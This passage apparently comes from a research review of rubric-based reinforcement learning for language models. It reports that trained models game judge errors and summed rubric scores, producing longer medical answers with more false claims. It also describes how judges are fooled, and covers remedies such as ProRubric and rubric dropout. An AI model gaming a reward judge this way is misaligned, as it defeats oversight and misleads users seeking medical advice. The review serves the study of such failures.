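The answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and made more claims, both true and false. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at eight points in training, so that hard questions wouldn't skew the results. When an answer met more presence-based criteria, it also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). Absence-based criteria had no such relationship with length.

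*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of this. In one, a user asks whether allergies cause coughing and whether there is a medicine for it. The model gives a reasonable answer, wishes the user well and signs off as "Qwen". It then adds a note on emergencies, signs off again, and starts over with "Detailed Information" and later "Detailed Medication Guidance". By the end it has recommended the antihistamine cetirizine four times.

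The other question is to find the work that a force field does on a particle moving round a circle. The model correctly calculates 2π. It then adds a verification step that wrongly describes the field as conservative, meaning that the work round any closed path would be zero. This contradicts the answer it has just given, but the model explains the contradiction away with a confused remark about the shape of the curve and repeats 2π. With or without the extra step, the answer would meet a criterion that requires 2π.

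### What happens when the rubric changes

All of this is correlation, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. The share of rubric weight on presence might cause the decline, or longer answers might raise coverage and irritate judges for some other reason. The researchers suggest three experiments: changing the category weights, adding criteria against particular faults, and updating the rubrics during training.

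Ryu and colleagues ran versions of all three. They used the same starting model, medical questions and instructions for the rubric-free judge, but a different training judge. Ordinary rubric training again produced the reversal, and it was far more severe. The trained model won 3.1 per cent of comparisons with the starting model, and its answers averaged 9,200 characters. Scores on presence-based criteria again rose, from 20.3 to 35.3 per cent, while scores on absence-based criteria fell from 40.4 to 37.2 per cent.

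Raising the weights of the absence-based criteria barely helped. The win rate went from 3.1 to 8.5 per cent on the medical test questions and from 7.1 to 6.3 per cent on HealthBench. Adding two general criteria to every rubric, that every part of the answer be necessary and that every claim be correct, gave win rates of 4.3 and 18.5 per cent respectively. Adding new criteria at every training step, based on a comparison of the model's current answers with the starting model's, worked best of the three, but the win rates were still only 10.6 and 22.1 per cent.

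These results count against the simplest form of the explanation, that the weights are lopsided and evening them out would fix the problem. They fit the broader argument better, because putting more weight on the listed faults does nothing about the unlisted ones. A general criterion against padding does cover those, but it is a yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer. An answer with forty needless sentences fails, and it still fails with thirty, so the model gets no credit for cutting ten. Ryu and colleagues designed a reward that scores each sentence for necessity and truth, which worked much better. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes the diagnosis altogether and attributes the problem more to adding up criteria than to missing ones.

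The HealthBench results raise a further difficulty, because the rubric-free judges preferred the starting model on only 57 per cent of the questions without ties, and the overall rating fell by a quarter of a point instead of a whole one. Mahmoud and colleagues note that HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5 per cent of their weight on absence. That balance might explain a smaller gain in coverage, but it can't explain why the rubric-free judges objected less, because they never saw those rubrics and the trained model was the same one, which had learned from RubricHub's. Length is a more likely reason, because answers to HealthBench questions grew by a factor of 1.7 rather than 2.8.

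Another result is open to both readings. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the starting model's instructions, the panel scored its medical answers at 0.75, compared with 0.25 without the rubric. A model trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38. A sceptic might argue that the untrained model could already write such answers and lacked only the list of what to mention. But half of the rubric's weight is on specific statements, and a criterion such as "States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass" tells the model what to say, so it could score higher without having known the fact.

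### Whether the rubric-free judges are right

The reversal is only as reliable as the judges who report it, and their instructions favoured shorter answers over longer ones with the same error rate. The instructions base the score for factual correctness on the number of errors: 7 for none, 5 for one or two, 3 for three or four, and 1 for five or more. An answer that makes 20 claims and gets one wrong therefore scores 5, while an answer that makes 60 and gets three wrong scores 3, even though both are wrong 5 per cent of the time.

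The model probably made more false claims because it made more claims overall. Meeting more presence-based criteria was associated with more false claims, but not with a higher share of false claims (the correlation was −0.01). The 0.85 fall in factual correctness therefore doesn't show that the model became less reliable sentence by sentence. Counting false claims is still a defensible way to grade medical advice, because a patient could act on any one of them, whatever else the answer says.

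The instructions also ask the judge to rate conciseness separately and to score a long list with several errors below a short, fully accurate answer, which is close to a description of the two models. Judges with different instructions might have put more value on completeness, and even judges with the same instructions can disagree. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges from different model families compared the same 300 pairs of science answers. They had no rubric but were told to consider needless length. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained model in 262 pairs and the starting model in 3. GPT-5.6-luna chose the trained model in 15 and the starting model in 151, with the rest tied or inconsistent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have given the extra completeness more weight than the extra length.

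An overall impression isn't obviously a better measure than a checklist. Medical schools have long used both in practical exams, where an examiner watches a student perform clinical tasks. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* notes that checklists make marking more objective but often miss why a student did badly, and that overall ratings can be subjective and biased. Earlier research suggested that experts' overall ratings tracked growing competence better than checklists did. But when *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* tested 45 physicians on heart ultrasound, both methods distinguished levels of expertise, and the checklist was more reliable. If anything, the comparison with medical exams makes rubric training look better than it is, because students can't take the exam thousands of times and adjust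 to the marks as a model does in training.

### How far the result carries

Mahmoud and colleagues trained each setup once, so their confidence intervals don't account for chance differences between training runs, which can be large. In medicine, the rubric-free win rate was about one in five in their experiment and one in thirty in Ryu and colleagues', which used the same starting model and rubrics. The two experiments used different training judges, which may explain some of the gap.

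*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a result in the same direction for medicine, using a different 4B model and three seeds. Training made the model's medical answers about four times as long. With ties excluded, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the starting model's answer in 66 per cent of pairs on average, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 94 per cent.

This view has not held up everywhere. In the same experiments, both judges almost always preferred the trained model in writing. They also preferred it in dialogue, though GPT-5.6-luna did so only by a narrow margin. The sceptical case is therefore strongest in medicine and uncertain in science, and, judging by these preferences, it is wrong about writing. It also rests on small models. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters only with the weak judge, to see whether larger models also exploit its mistakes. None of these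 studies tested whether the rubric-free reversal persists in a model of that size after training with a strong judge.

### Whether "better-sounding" is the right charge

In medicine, judges without the rubric liked the answers less after rubric training, when they should have liked them more if training had only made the answers sound better. Conciseness, which is largely a matter of presentation, fell the most. About three quarters of the gain in coverage came from stating facts the rubric required, a fifth from safety disclaimers and only a twentieth from style and communication, calculated by multiplying each category's improvement by its share of the weight. If the rubrics are medically accurate, the trained model gave people more correct information. It also gave them more incorrect information and much more to read.

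The medical evidence therefore fits the criticism that the answers are overloaded, which is a different fault from polish and needs a different remedy. Polish could still matter to readers who are easier to impress, such as a worried parent. The judges were told to look for padding and count false claims, and they have read enough medicine to try, but the parent has neither advantage. None of these comparisons measured which answer people would prefer.

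## The view that the result depends on how the reward is built

The models that gave these overloaded answers were trained with a reward that adds up points for separate criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that adding up the points causes much of the harm. Even if a rubric lists the right criteria and the judge checks them correctly, points for easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one. To test this, the researchers kept the criteria word for word and changed only how they turned the judge's verdicts into a score.

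### Coverage up, appropriateness down

The researchers scored their medical models on HealthBench in two ways. They measured coverage with the criteria specific to each conversation, and what they call appropriateness with the physicians' consensus criteria, which focus on the main decision. They did not use either set of criteria in training.

Standard rubric training raised the 4B model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8B model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the 4B runs and tested them every 50 steps, most of the drop came in the first 50 steps, when appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9. It ended at 23.8.

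One test conversation consists of the words "My baby has a fever." Two consensus criteria apply. The first requires a suitably urgent referral that isn't wordy enough to distract the user from seeking care. The second requires the model either to get the information it needs to recognise an emergency or to give advice for each likely situation. The trained model wrote 10,890 characters and failed both.

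A model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded these answers, and no clinician scored them. On HealthBench answers that physicians had already graded, its agreement with them was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, close to the average physician's 0.65. The gap was wider on criteria about complex responses, at 0.45 against 0.57. Appropriateness also fell when two other judges scored it. The score dropped from 78.0 to 69.8 with a judge from the training judge's family and from 33.7 to 14.4 with GPT-5.6-luna, so the direction of the change is better established than its size.

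### Why easy criteria pay best

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model meets criterion $i$. If all the weights are positive, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Each criterion adds its share of the total weight to the reward, however hard it is to meet. In the invented case of the feverish newborn, the urgent referral adds 10/35 and the thermometer advice 5/35. To get the referral right, a model has to treat a newborn's fever differently from an older child's, whereas thermometer advice suits almost any question about fever. A model that can't reliably make that distinction can still get the points for thermometers, fluids and clothing.

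This argument describes what the reward favors, but it doesn't prove that models will learn to get the easy points. The researchers therefore checked the reward before training. They edited the starting model's answers to 300 clinical cases and had the training judge score them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test changed it by only 0.3 points, and deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9. A paraphrase that kept the meaning changed the reward by 1.1 points, so the changes of 0.3 and 0.9 are too small to matter.

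Deleting the key advice lowers the score very little, which suggests that the problem begins before a model trades points on one criterion for points on another. The medical rubrics have around 30 criteria each, so an average criterion carries just over 3 per cent of the weight, and the most important sentence in an answer may be worth no more than that.

### Changing one part of the training at a time

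The researchers then trained the 4B medical model in several ways on the same questions. The table gives averages over three seeds, except for the starting model.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
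| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Changing the weights made no useful difference across thousands of real rubrics, though a larger weight on the referral would fix the newborn example. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no points for formatting or duplicates, and subtracted points for needless tests.

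Halving the length limit didn't help much either. It shortened answers by 42 per cent but raised appropriateness by only about a point. The answers were still more than twice as long as the starting model's, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if training left length unchanged.

A KL penalty lowers the model's reward as its word probabilities move away from those of the starting model. With a strong penalty, appropriateness recovered to 49.3, but the model kept only about a third of its gain in coverage. The researchers conclude that the penalty works by stopping the model from learning.

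Two changes to how the reward combines the verdicts helped more. In one, the researchers sorted the criteria into groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. In the other, the judge read the whole checklist and gave one overall mark, a method Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation. Both raised appropriateness by 9 to 11 points without reducing coverage, and both had a similar effect on the 8B model.

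Fine-tuning the starting model to imitate good answers did better still. The answers came ready-made from the same rubric collection, and each was the best of six attempts by rubric score. The fine-tuned model scored 66.3 for appropriateness, well above the starting model, and its full HealthBench score of 35.1 was about the same as ProRubric's 34.7. Choosing good answers with a rubric therefore doesn't have to make advice worse, though this kind of training did lower exam scores.

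### How ProRubric groups the criteria

ProRubric, the remedy the researchers propose, sorts a rubric into two to five groups that correspond to stages of a clinical protocol, such as ruling out an emergency or deciding where the patient should go. Let $q_i$ be 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ (or, for a criterion that describes a fault, avoids the fault) and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the $q_i$ of all the criteria in group $k$ gives the group's score, $g_k$. This is 1 only if every $q_i$ in the group is 1, so one failure loses the whole group's points. The group's weight, $W_k$, is the sum of its criteria's weights, ignoring minus signs. With $K$ groups, the reward is

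$$R_{\text{grouped}}=\frac{W_1 g_1+W_2 g_2+\dots+W_K g_K}{W_1+W_2+\dots+W_K}$$

Suppose the newborn rubric has two groups of criteria, one covering the referral and when to call an ambulance, and the other covering the thermometer, fluids and clothing. Answer A meets both criteria in the first group and none in the second, so its score stays at 20/35, or 0.57. Answer B explains when to call an ambulance but misses the referral, so it earns none of the 20 points for the first group. It keeps the 15 points for home care, and its score drops from 0.71 to 0.43. The update would now make answers like A more likely.

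Grouping also changes how much each criterion is worth to the model. Suppose the model meets each criterion independently of the others, and let $P_{\text{rest}}$ be the probability that an answer meets all the other criteria in the same group. Going from never meeting a criterion in group $k$ to always meeting it then raises the expected reward by

$$\frac{W_k}{W_1+W_2+\dots+W_K}\times P_{\text{rest}}$$

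Under the plain sum, always giving the referral instead of never giving it adds 10/35, or 0.29, to the expected reward. With the groups above, it adds 0.46 if the model explains when to call an ambulance in 80 per cent of its answers, but only 0.06 if it does so in 10 per cent. The grouped reward therefore encourages the model to complete a group it has nearly mastered, but gives it little incentive to learn the most important item in a group it usually fails.

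Grouping does not address faults that no criterion covers. ProRubric therefore uses a language model to rewrite each group as a short paragraph ending in a failure clause, which lists the conditions under which a response loses the group's points. In the editing test, the rewriting cut the reward for naming an item from 7.3 points to 2.2 and made the needless test lower the score by 5.8 points. Deleting the key recommendation still lowered the score by only 2.2 points.

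A published example shows how the most important advice can still carry little weight in the reward. The user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and the rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points. ProRubric divides these into four groups: 59 points for directing the user to urgent care, 118 for possible causes, 36 for the tests to expect and 20 for clear communication. An answer that never sends the user to hospital could still earn 174 points, or 75 per cent, from the other three groups. The failure clause for the urgent-care group also requires advice about not eating or drinking. An answer that sends the user straight to hospital but omits this advice loses the same 59 points as one that presents the injuries as minor.

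ProRubric improved on the weighted sum with all three seeds, by 7.7 to 15.5 points of appropriateness. On the question about the baby's fever, its answer met both criteria and was about half as long as the other trained model's. When the researchers limited both models to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), a judge without a rubric chose ProRubric's answer in 83 per cent of decided medical pairs and 79 per cent of decided science pairs.

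ProRubric compares less favourably with the starting model. Its appropriateness score of 36.8 is still 17 points lower. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's medical answers in about two thirds of decided pairs, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the starting model's in 80 per cent. The researchers describe the result as a better trade-off between coverage and appropriateness, since the starting model's answers leave out much of what the rubrics require.

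### How much of the damage comes from adding

Grouping and an overall mark each recover less than two fifths of the 28 points lost under the weighted sum. The researchers attribute the remaining loss to ProRubric still adding up its group scores, which means a longer answer can still earn more.

One of their experiments counts against this explanation. They merged each rubric into a single description with one yes-or-no verdict, so there was nothing to add up. Appropriateness was 36.9, almost the same as with several groups, and the answers still grew to 9,600 characters. This reward gave a weak signal, because in about two thirds of cases all the answers to a question scored the same. The judge may also have weighed the parts of the description informally. Even so, the model learned to write too much without an explicit sum.

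Missing criteria also matter. The researchers added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 with the weighted sum, about as much as grouping the original criteria did, and from 36.8 to 43.1 with ProRubric. The researchers don't count the criterion as part of their method because it covers nearly the same ground as the consensus criteria. Still, the result supports Mahmoud and colleagues, who blame incomplete rubrics, as much as it supports the case against summing scores. Incomplete rubrics and summed scores seem to be separate faults, and correcting both helps more than correcting either one.

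The best evidence that the form of the reward matters comes from adding a moderate KL penalty. With this penalty, the weighted sum scored 27.9 on appropriateness and 27.7 on coverage, while ProRubric scored 48.0 and 30.5, with answers averaging 4,900 characters. This version kept nearly half of ProRubric's gain in coverage and lost only six points of appropriateness compared with the starting model. The researchers had set targets in advance for ProRubric's lead, at least 10 points with a weak penalty and at least 5 with a strong one. It met the first target but missed the second, leading by 4.3 points.

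### Why the damage differs between fields

To compare fields, the researchers used four general criteria: whether an answer deals with the main request first, suits the user's situation, includes only useful material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored answers to 200 questions in each field. The last two columns show how much the weighted-sum reward rose when the researchers edited the starting model's answers.

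| Field | Starting score | Change, weighted sum | Change, ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

In medicine, the model can earn points by mentioning items or by explaining more. Science criteria often require a derivation, such as working out a threshold energy, and naming an item earns nothing. A model trained on them has to add real content, which makes its answers less focused but not empty. In science, grouping the original criteria or giving one overall mark recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so rewriting the criteria also mattered.

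This also helps explain why two judges disagreed sharply about the science answers in the rubric-free comparison. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answers overall but marked them lower for appropriateness. The answers were as likely as before to address the main request but much more likely to contain redundant material.

The explanation doesn't fit writing, which improved even though extra material raises the reward about as much there as in dialogue. The researchers don't settle on a reason. The rubrics also differ by field. Science rubrics average 7.5 criteria, graded by importance, while the others have about 27 to 32. Four fields are too few to tell whether the subject or the rubric's structure makes the difference.

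### Other ways to combine the verdicts

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a stricter rule. If an answer clearly fails one essential criterion, or only partly meets two, its reward is zero. This prevents the car-accident answer from earning 75 per cent without telling the user to go to hospital, provided someone has marked that advice as essential. But the model learns nothing from a question if every answer to it fails an essential criterion.

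*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) focuses on criteria that depend on one another. An answer might earn points for explaining what to tell the emergency doctor even if it never advises the user to see one. The paper's method maps which criteria are prerequisites for others and reduces the credit when a prerequisite is probably unmet. ProRubric doesn't need this map, but its groups can't represent cases where one criterion matters only if another is met.

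In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) also try to improve the sum, using judges that return a degree of confidence instead of yes or no. A judge may be more decisive about some criteria than others, which gives those criteria more influence even when the weights are equal. Equalising the criteria's influence made the rankings worse, so the researchers limit how much any one criterion can separate two answers. But they define the better answer as the one that meets more criteria, which would put Answer B above Answer A.

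*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from educational testing. The method estimates how hard each criterion is to meet and how well it separates good answers from bad ones, then finds the level of quality that best explains which criteria an answer was judged to meet. Two answers with the same point total can therefore receive different rewards. On a 4B model, this raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points compared with using the weighted sum as the reward. The method assumes that a better answer is more likely to meet every criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives reason to doubt this in medicine, where answers that cover more minor points can make a worse main decision.

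### Criteria that change during training

If the problem is that nobody can list every fault in advance, one possible solution is to add criteria to the rubric as faults appear. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, developed OnlineRubrics to do this. At each step, another model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current model and one from an earlier version. It turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria, and a further step removes duplicates.

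One example is a question about testing for carbon dioxide. The original criterion requires only that the answer mention limewater turning milky. An answer that adds an accurate but irrelevant remark about solubility therefore gets the same score as one that adds a useful remark about what the test shows. Comparing the two answers could produce a criterion that separates them.

The formal argument for OnlineRubrics is that the error in each update has an upper limit:

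$$\lVert g_U-g_R\rVert\le C\,\lVert w_I\rVert_1$$

Here $g_U$ is the average update under a complete list of criteria, $g_R$ is the update under the actual rubric, $\lVert w_I\rVert_1$ is the total weight of the missing criteria, and $C$ depends on the model. Adding the right criteria lowers the limit. But the proof assumes that the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum, which contradicts the argument for ProRubric.

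The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with human-written rubrics. AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a model judge compares answers with those of a reference model. It also gives a win rate corrected for length.

| Training | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Corrected for length (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Fixed human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Fixed rubrics plus general requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 |
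| OnlineRubrics, compared with the starting model | 54.0 | 31.5 |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 |

Correcting for length removes the entire gain from fixed rubrics. It shrinks OnlineRubrics' gain on AlpacaEval from about 25 points to two or three, and a fixed set of general requirements does nearly as well. OnlineRubrics also did slightly better than fixed rubrics on tests with known answers, so it seems to improve the answers a little. Ryu and colleagues' method, which also changes the criteria, helped only modestly in medicine.

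*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applies evolving rubrics to an 8B model that searches for sources and writes long reports with citations. A language model first writes criteria using search results, so they can include facts it doesn't already know. During training, it reads the 8B model's reports and adds criteria for new strengths and faults. For example, if the 8B model starts copying passages from its sources to improve its citation score, a new criterion can penalise the copying. The system keeps only the criteria on which the current reports differ most.

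Rubric training raised DR Tulu's average on four tests of long reports from 53.9 to 65.6, including a rise from 38.1 to 52.8 on HealthBench. Most of this gain didn't depend on changing the rubrics during training. Using only the initial search-based criteria lowered scores by at most 2 points, though the gap was widening as training went on. The source of the initial criteria also mattered. In a shorter experiment, criteria written with search results raised the average from 54.7 to 56.7, while criteria written without them raised it to 55.6 and lowered the HealthBench score. But all four main tests use rubrics, so they can't show whether readers would find the reports better. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward didn't always lead to higher test scores.

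### Training without a judge

A rubric can also guide training without a judge grading the answers or a formula adding up points into a score. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the same model. The student sees only the question and writes an answer. The teacher, which stays fixed, sees the question, the rubric and the student's answer so far. At each position, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's.

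Self-distillation relies on models scoring much higher on a rubric when they can see it. Qwen2.5-7B's score on medical questions rose from 33 to 78 when the researchers put the rubric in its instructions. Training transfers only part of this improvement, because the student must answer without the rubric and lacks some of the facts in it. Across four models, self-distillation raised medical rubric scores by 6.1 points on average, compared with 5.9 for ordinary rubric training. In science, the gains were 4.9 and 4.5. Most of these figures come from single training runs, so the two methods are effectively tied.

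They differed more in what they added to the answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers had a language model extract the medical claims from each answer and check them.

| Model | Claims per answer | False claims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.8 | 30.5 |
| Ordinary rubric training | 38.4 | 45.1 |
| Self-distillation | 25.8 | 35.1 |

In this experiment, ordinary rubric training raised the number of false claims from roughly 5 per answer to 17, while self-distillation raised it to 9. The share of claims that were false also grew, so longer answers don't fully explain the increase. Ordinary training used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, which may have made the problem worse. With a stronger judge, it matched self-distillation on the medical rubrics and beat it in science, but its answers were still longer. The researchers did not report checking that version for false claims.

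*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a similar self-distillation method with a smaller length limit. The model's appropriateness fell to 41.7, a smaller drop than under any weighted-sum reward without a KL penalty, and its coverage fell slightly, from 26.6 to 25.6. In that experiment, removing the judge and the weighted sum limited the loss of appropriateness but did not improve coverage.

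## Whether the gains survive a change of judge

Most rubric training uses a judge, and every judge makes mistakes. A model can learn to exploit those mistakes, which raises its score without helping the person asking. To check for this, researchers save copies of the model at intervals during training and have each copy answer the same test questions. The training judge and a held-out judge then score the same answers against the same rubrics.

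A difference between the training judge's score and the held-out judge's score at one point in training means little, because one judge may be stricter. But if the training judge's score keeps rising while the held-out judge's score levels off or falls, the later gains probably come from the training judge's mistakes. In one experiment on writing research plans, the two scores diverged after step 120.

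The test can't detect a fault that the rubric leaves out, because both judges work from the same rubric.

### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues ran the same training with two judges, the cheap and fairly weak GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, which is much more expensive to run. Before training, they compared each judge's verdicts on the starting model's answers with the majority vote of their panel of three frontier models. The middle columns of the table give the results as shares of all verdicts.

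| Training judge | Field | Agrees with panel (%) | Passes what the panel fails (%) | Fails what the panel passes (%) | Exploitation rate in training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 39, rising to 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 | 63, rising to 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 15 to 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 19 to 28 |

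The last column measures how much of what the model has just learned to get credit for is undeserved. Every 25 steps, the researchers compared the current model's answers to 300 test questions with those from the previous check. Let $N_i$ be 1 if the training judge passes criterion $i$ now but didn't last time, and let $J_i$ be 1 if all three panel judges say the current answer fails it. With $w_i$ as the criterion's weight, and summing over all the questions,

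$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_i w_i N_i J_i}{\sum_i w_i N_i}$$

Suppose the training judge newly passes two criteria in the feverish newborn case, the urgent referral (10 points) and the thermometer advice (5 points). The answer explains the thermometer, but it only says the parent might mention the fever to a doctor at some point. If all three panel judges reject the referral, the rate is 10/15, or 67 per cent. If even one accepts it, the rate is zero, so the measure tends to understate the problem.

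Training reinforces whatever earns points, including the judge's mistakes, so a modest error rate on ordinary answers can become a large one on the answers that training produces. As a judge, GPT-4o-mini had an agreement rate of 82.9 per cent, and it gave undeserved credit on only about one medical criterion in ten before training. By the end of training, about two thirds of its new credit was undeserved.

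Part of the rise may come from the remaining criteria being harder late in training. By then, the judge has already passed most of the criteria the model can really meet, so more of the new passes would be mistakes even if the model had learned nothing about the judge. This doesn't explain why the panel's score stopped rising and then slipped while the training judge's score kept climbing, or why the rate didn't rise with the strong judge.

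Larger models had the same problem. In medicine, with the weak judge, the rate for the 14B and 32B models also started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points. The panel did score their answers higher than the 7B model's, as expected from more capable models.

### What the judges get wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 undeserved passes to find out how the training judges went wrong. GPT-5.4 read the judges' explanations and described each mistake in a sentence, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into three kinds. The examples below are invented.

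| Mistake | Share (%) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0 | The answer must recommend urgent care and explain why. It gives no reason. |
| Reading in something unstated | 34.6 | The answer must tell the parent to have the baby seen today. It says only that fever in newborns can be serious. |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4 | The answer must name 38°C as the threshold for fever. It discusses how to take a temperature. |

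The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the mistakes come from the task of checking rubrics rather than from the weaknesses of a particular model. If so, a held-out judge will make some of them too. But models also described and sorted the mistakes, which may have made the two judges look more alike than they are.

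*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested more directly whether a judge's verdict depends on what the answer contains. In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have check-ups and whether that depends on the region. One criterion required the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only said that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as met.

Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for some criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion required, leaving the general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still passed 82.0 per cent of the criteria it had passed before the deletion, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini passed 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general remarks and kept the required content, the figures were 93.1 and 95.0 per cent. Deleting the required content therefore changed GPT-4o-mini's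 verdict only about 11 percentage points more often than deleting general remarks did.

Some of those answers may never have met the criterion, and the model that made the deletions may have missed a few phrases. Even so, the result may help explain an experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where deleting an answer's key recommendation barely lowered its reward. The drop was small partly because each criterion carries little weight, but the judge may also have failed to detect the deletion.

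Fan and Yoon also trained an 8B model on HealthBench conversations with each of these two judges. In both cases the training reward rose while scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell. In their remedy, the judge gives three scores for each criterion, for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it, and only the lowest score counts. The full method also rewrites unclear criteria and changes their weights during training.

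On PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, the full method raised the 8B model's score to 76.8 per cent, from 70.0 with ordinary GRPO. But three other GRPO variants reached 76.2 to 76.6 without the method. Removing only the evidence checks lowered a 4B model's score on the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard by 1.22 points. Each version was trained only once, so differences this small could be due to chance. This evidence that the remedy works is weaker than the deletion test's evidence that the fault exists.

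### When to stop training

If early training brings real gains and later training brings mostly undeserved credit, a developer could stop between the two. The training judge's score doesn't show when to stop, because it keeps rising. A developer can find that point with a panel of frontier models, but running the panel on every criterion at every check is expensive.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write ten answers to each question. They then calculate how probable those answers are under the same model with the rubric and without it. If $\ell_{\text{with}}$ and $\ell_{\text{without}}$ are the average log-probabilities per token, the self-internalization gap is

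$$\Delta=\text{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{without}}-\ell_{\text{with}}\right)$$

The gap is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the answers the model writes without the checklist become more like those it would have written with it. Self-distillation uses the same comparison for training, but here it is only a measurement.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap tracked the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. In the medical runs with larger models, the gap indicated almost the same stopping point as the panel's score. The practical gain was small, though, because choosing the checkpoint that the training judge scored highest lost only 0.45 to 1.81 per cent of the panel's score. The main problem with the weak judge in those runs was that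 the second half of training achieved almost nothing.

The signal also measures only whether the model's writing meets the rubric's criteria, so it can't show whether those criteria are the right ones or whether any are missing. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, yet the panel preferred the starting model to the final one when it judged without a rubric.

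Stopping at the right time matters more when the decline is steep, as Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Dropout*, another study with authors at Scale AI. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much, graded the models' answers to questions outside the training set.

For the 8B model in medicine, the held-out judge's score on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240. It then declined, averaging 28.2 over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's score climbed to 72. In science, the held-out judge's score on ResearchQA, a set of questions about scholarly research, peaked at 67.5 and then fell about 22 points by step 600.

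Yang and colleagues argue that a judge's bias can't turn a rise in scores into a fall, because a judge that is always ten points too harsh lowers the whole curve by ten points without changing its shape. They concede that the argument fails if the judge's harshness changes as the answers change. Claude Sonnet might, for instance, score the style the model drifts into especially harshly. In science, at least, the answers themselves remove most of the doubt. Late in training they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one hit the length limit.

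Their remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random 30 or 50 per cent of the criteria from the reward at each step. All the answers to a question lose the same criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. Let $d_i$ be the difference between an answer's verdict on criterion $i$ and its group's average, and let $f$ be the chance of dropping a criterion. If the training drops each criterion independently, an answer's lead over its group shrinks on average by the factor $1-f$, which the later standardisation undoes. What remains is noise with variance

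$$f(1-f)\sum_i w_i^2 d_i^2$$

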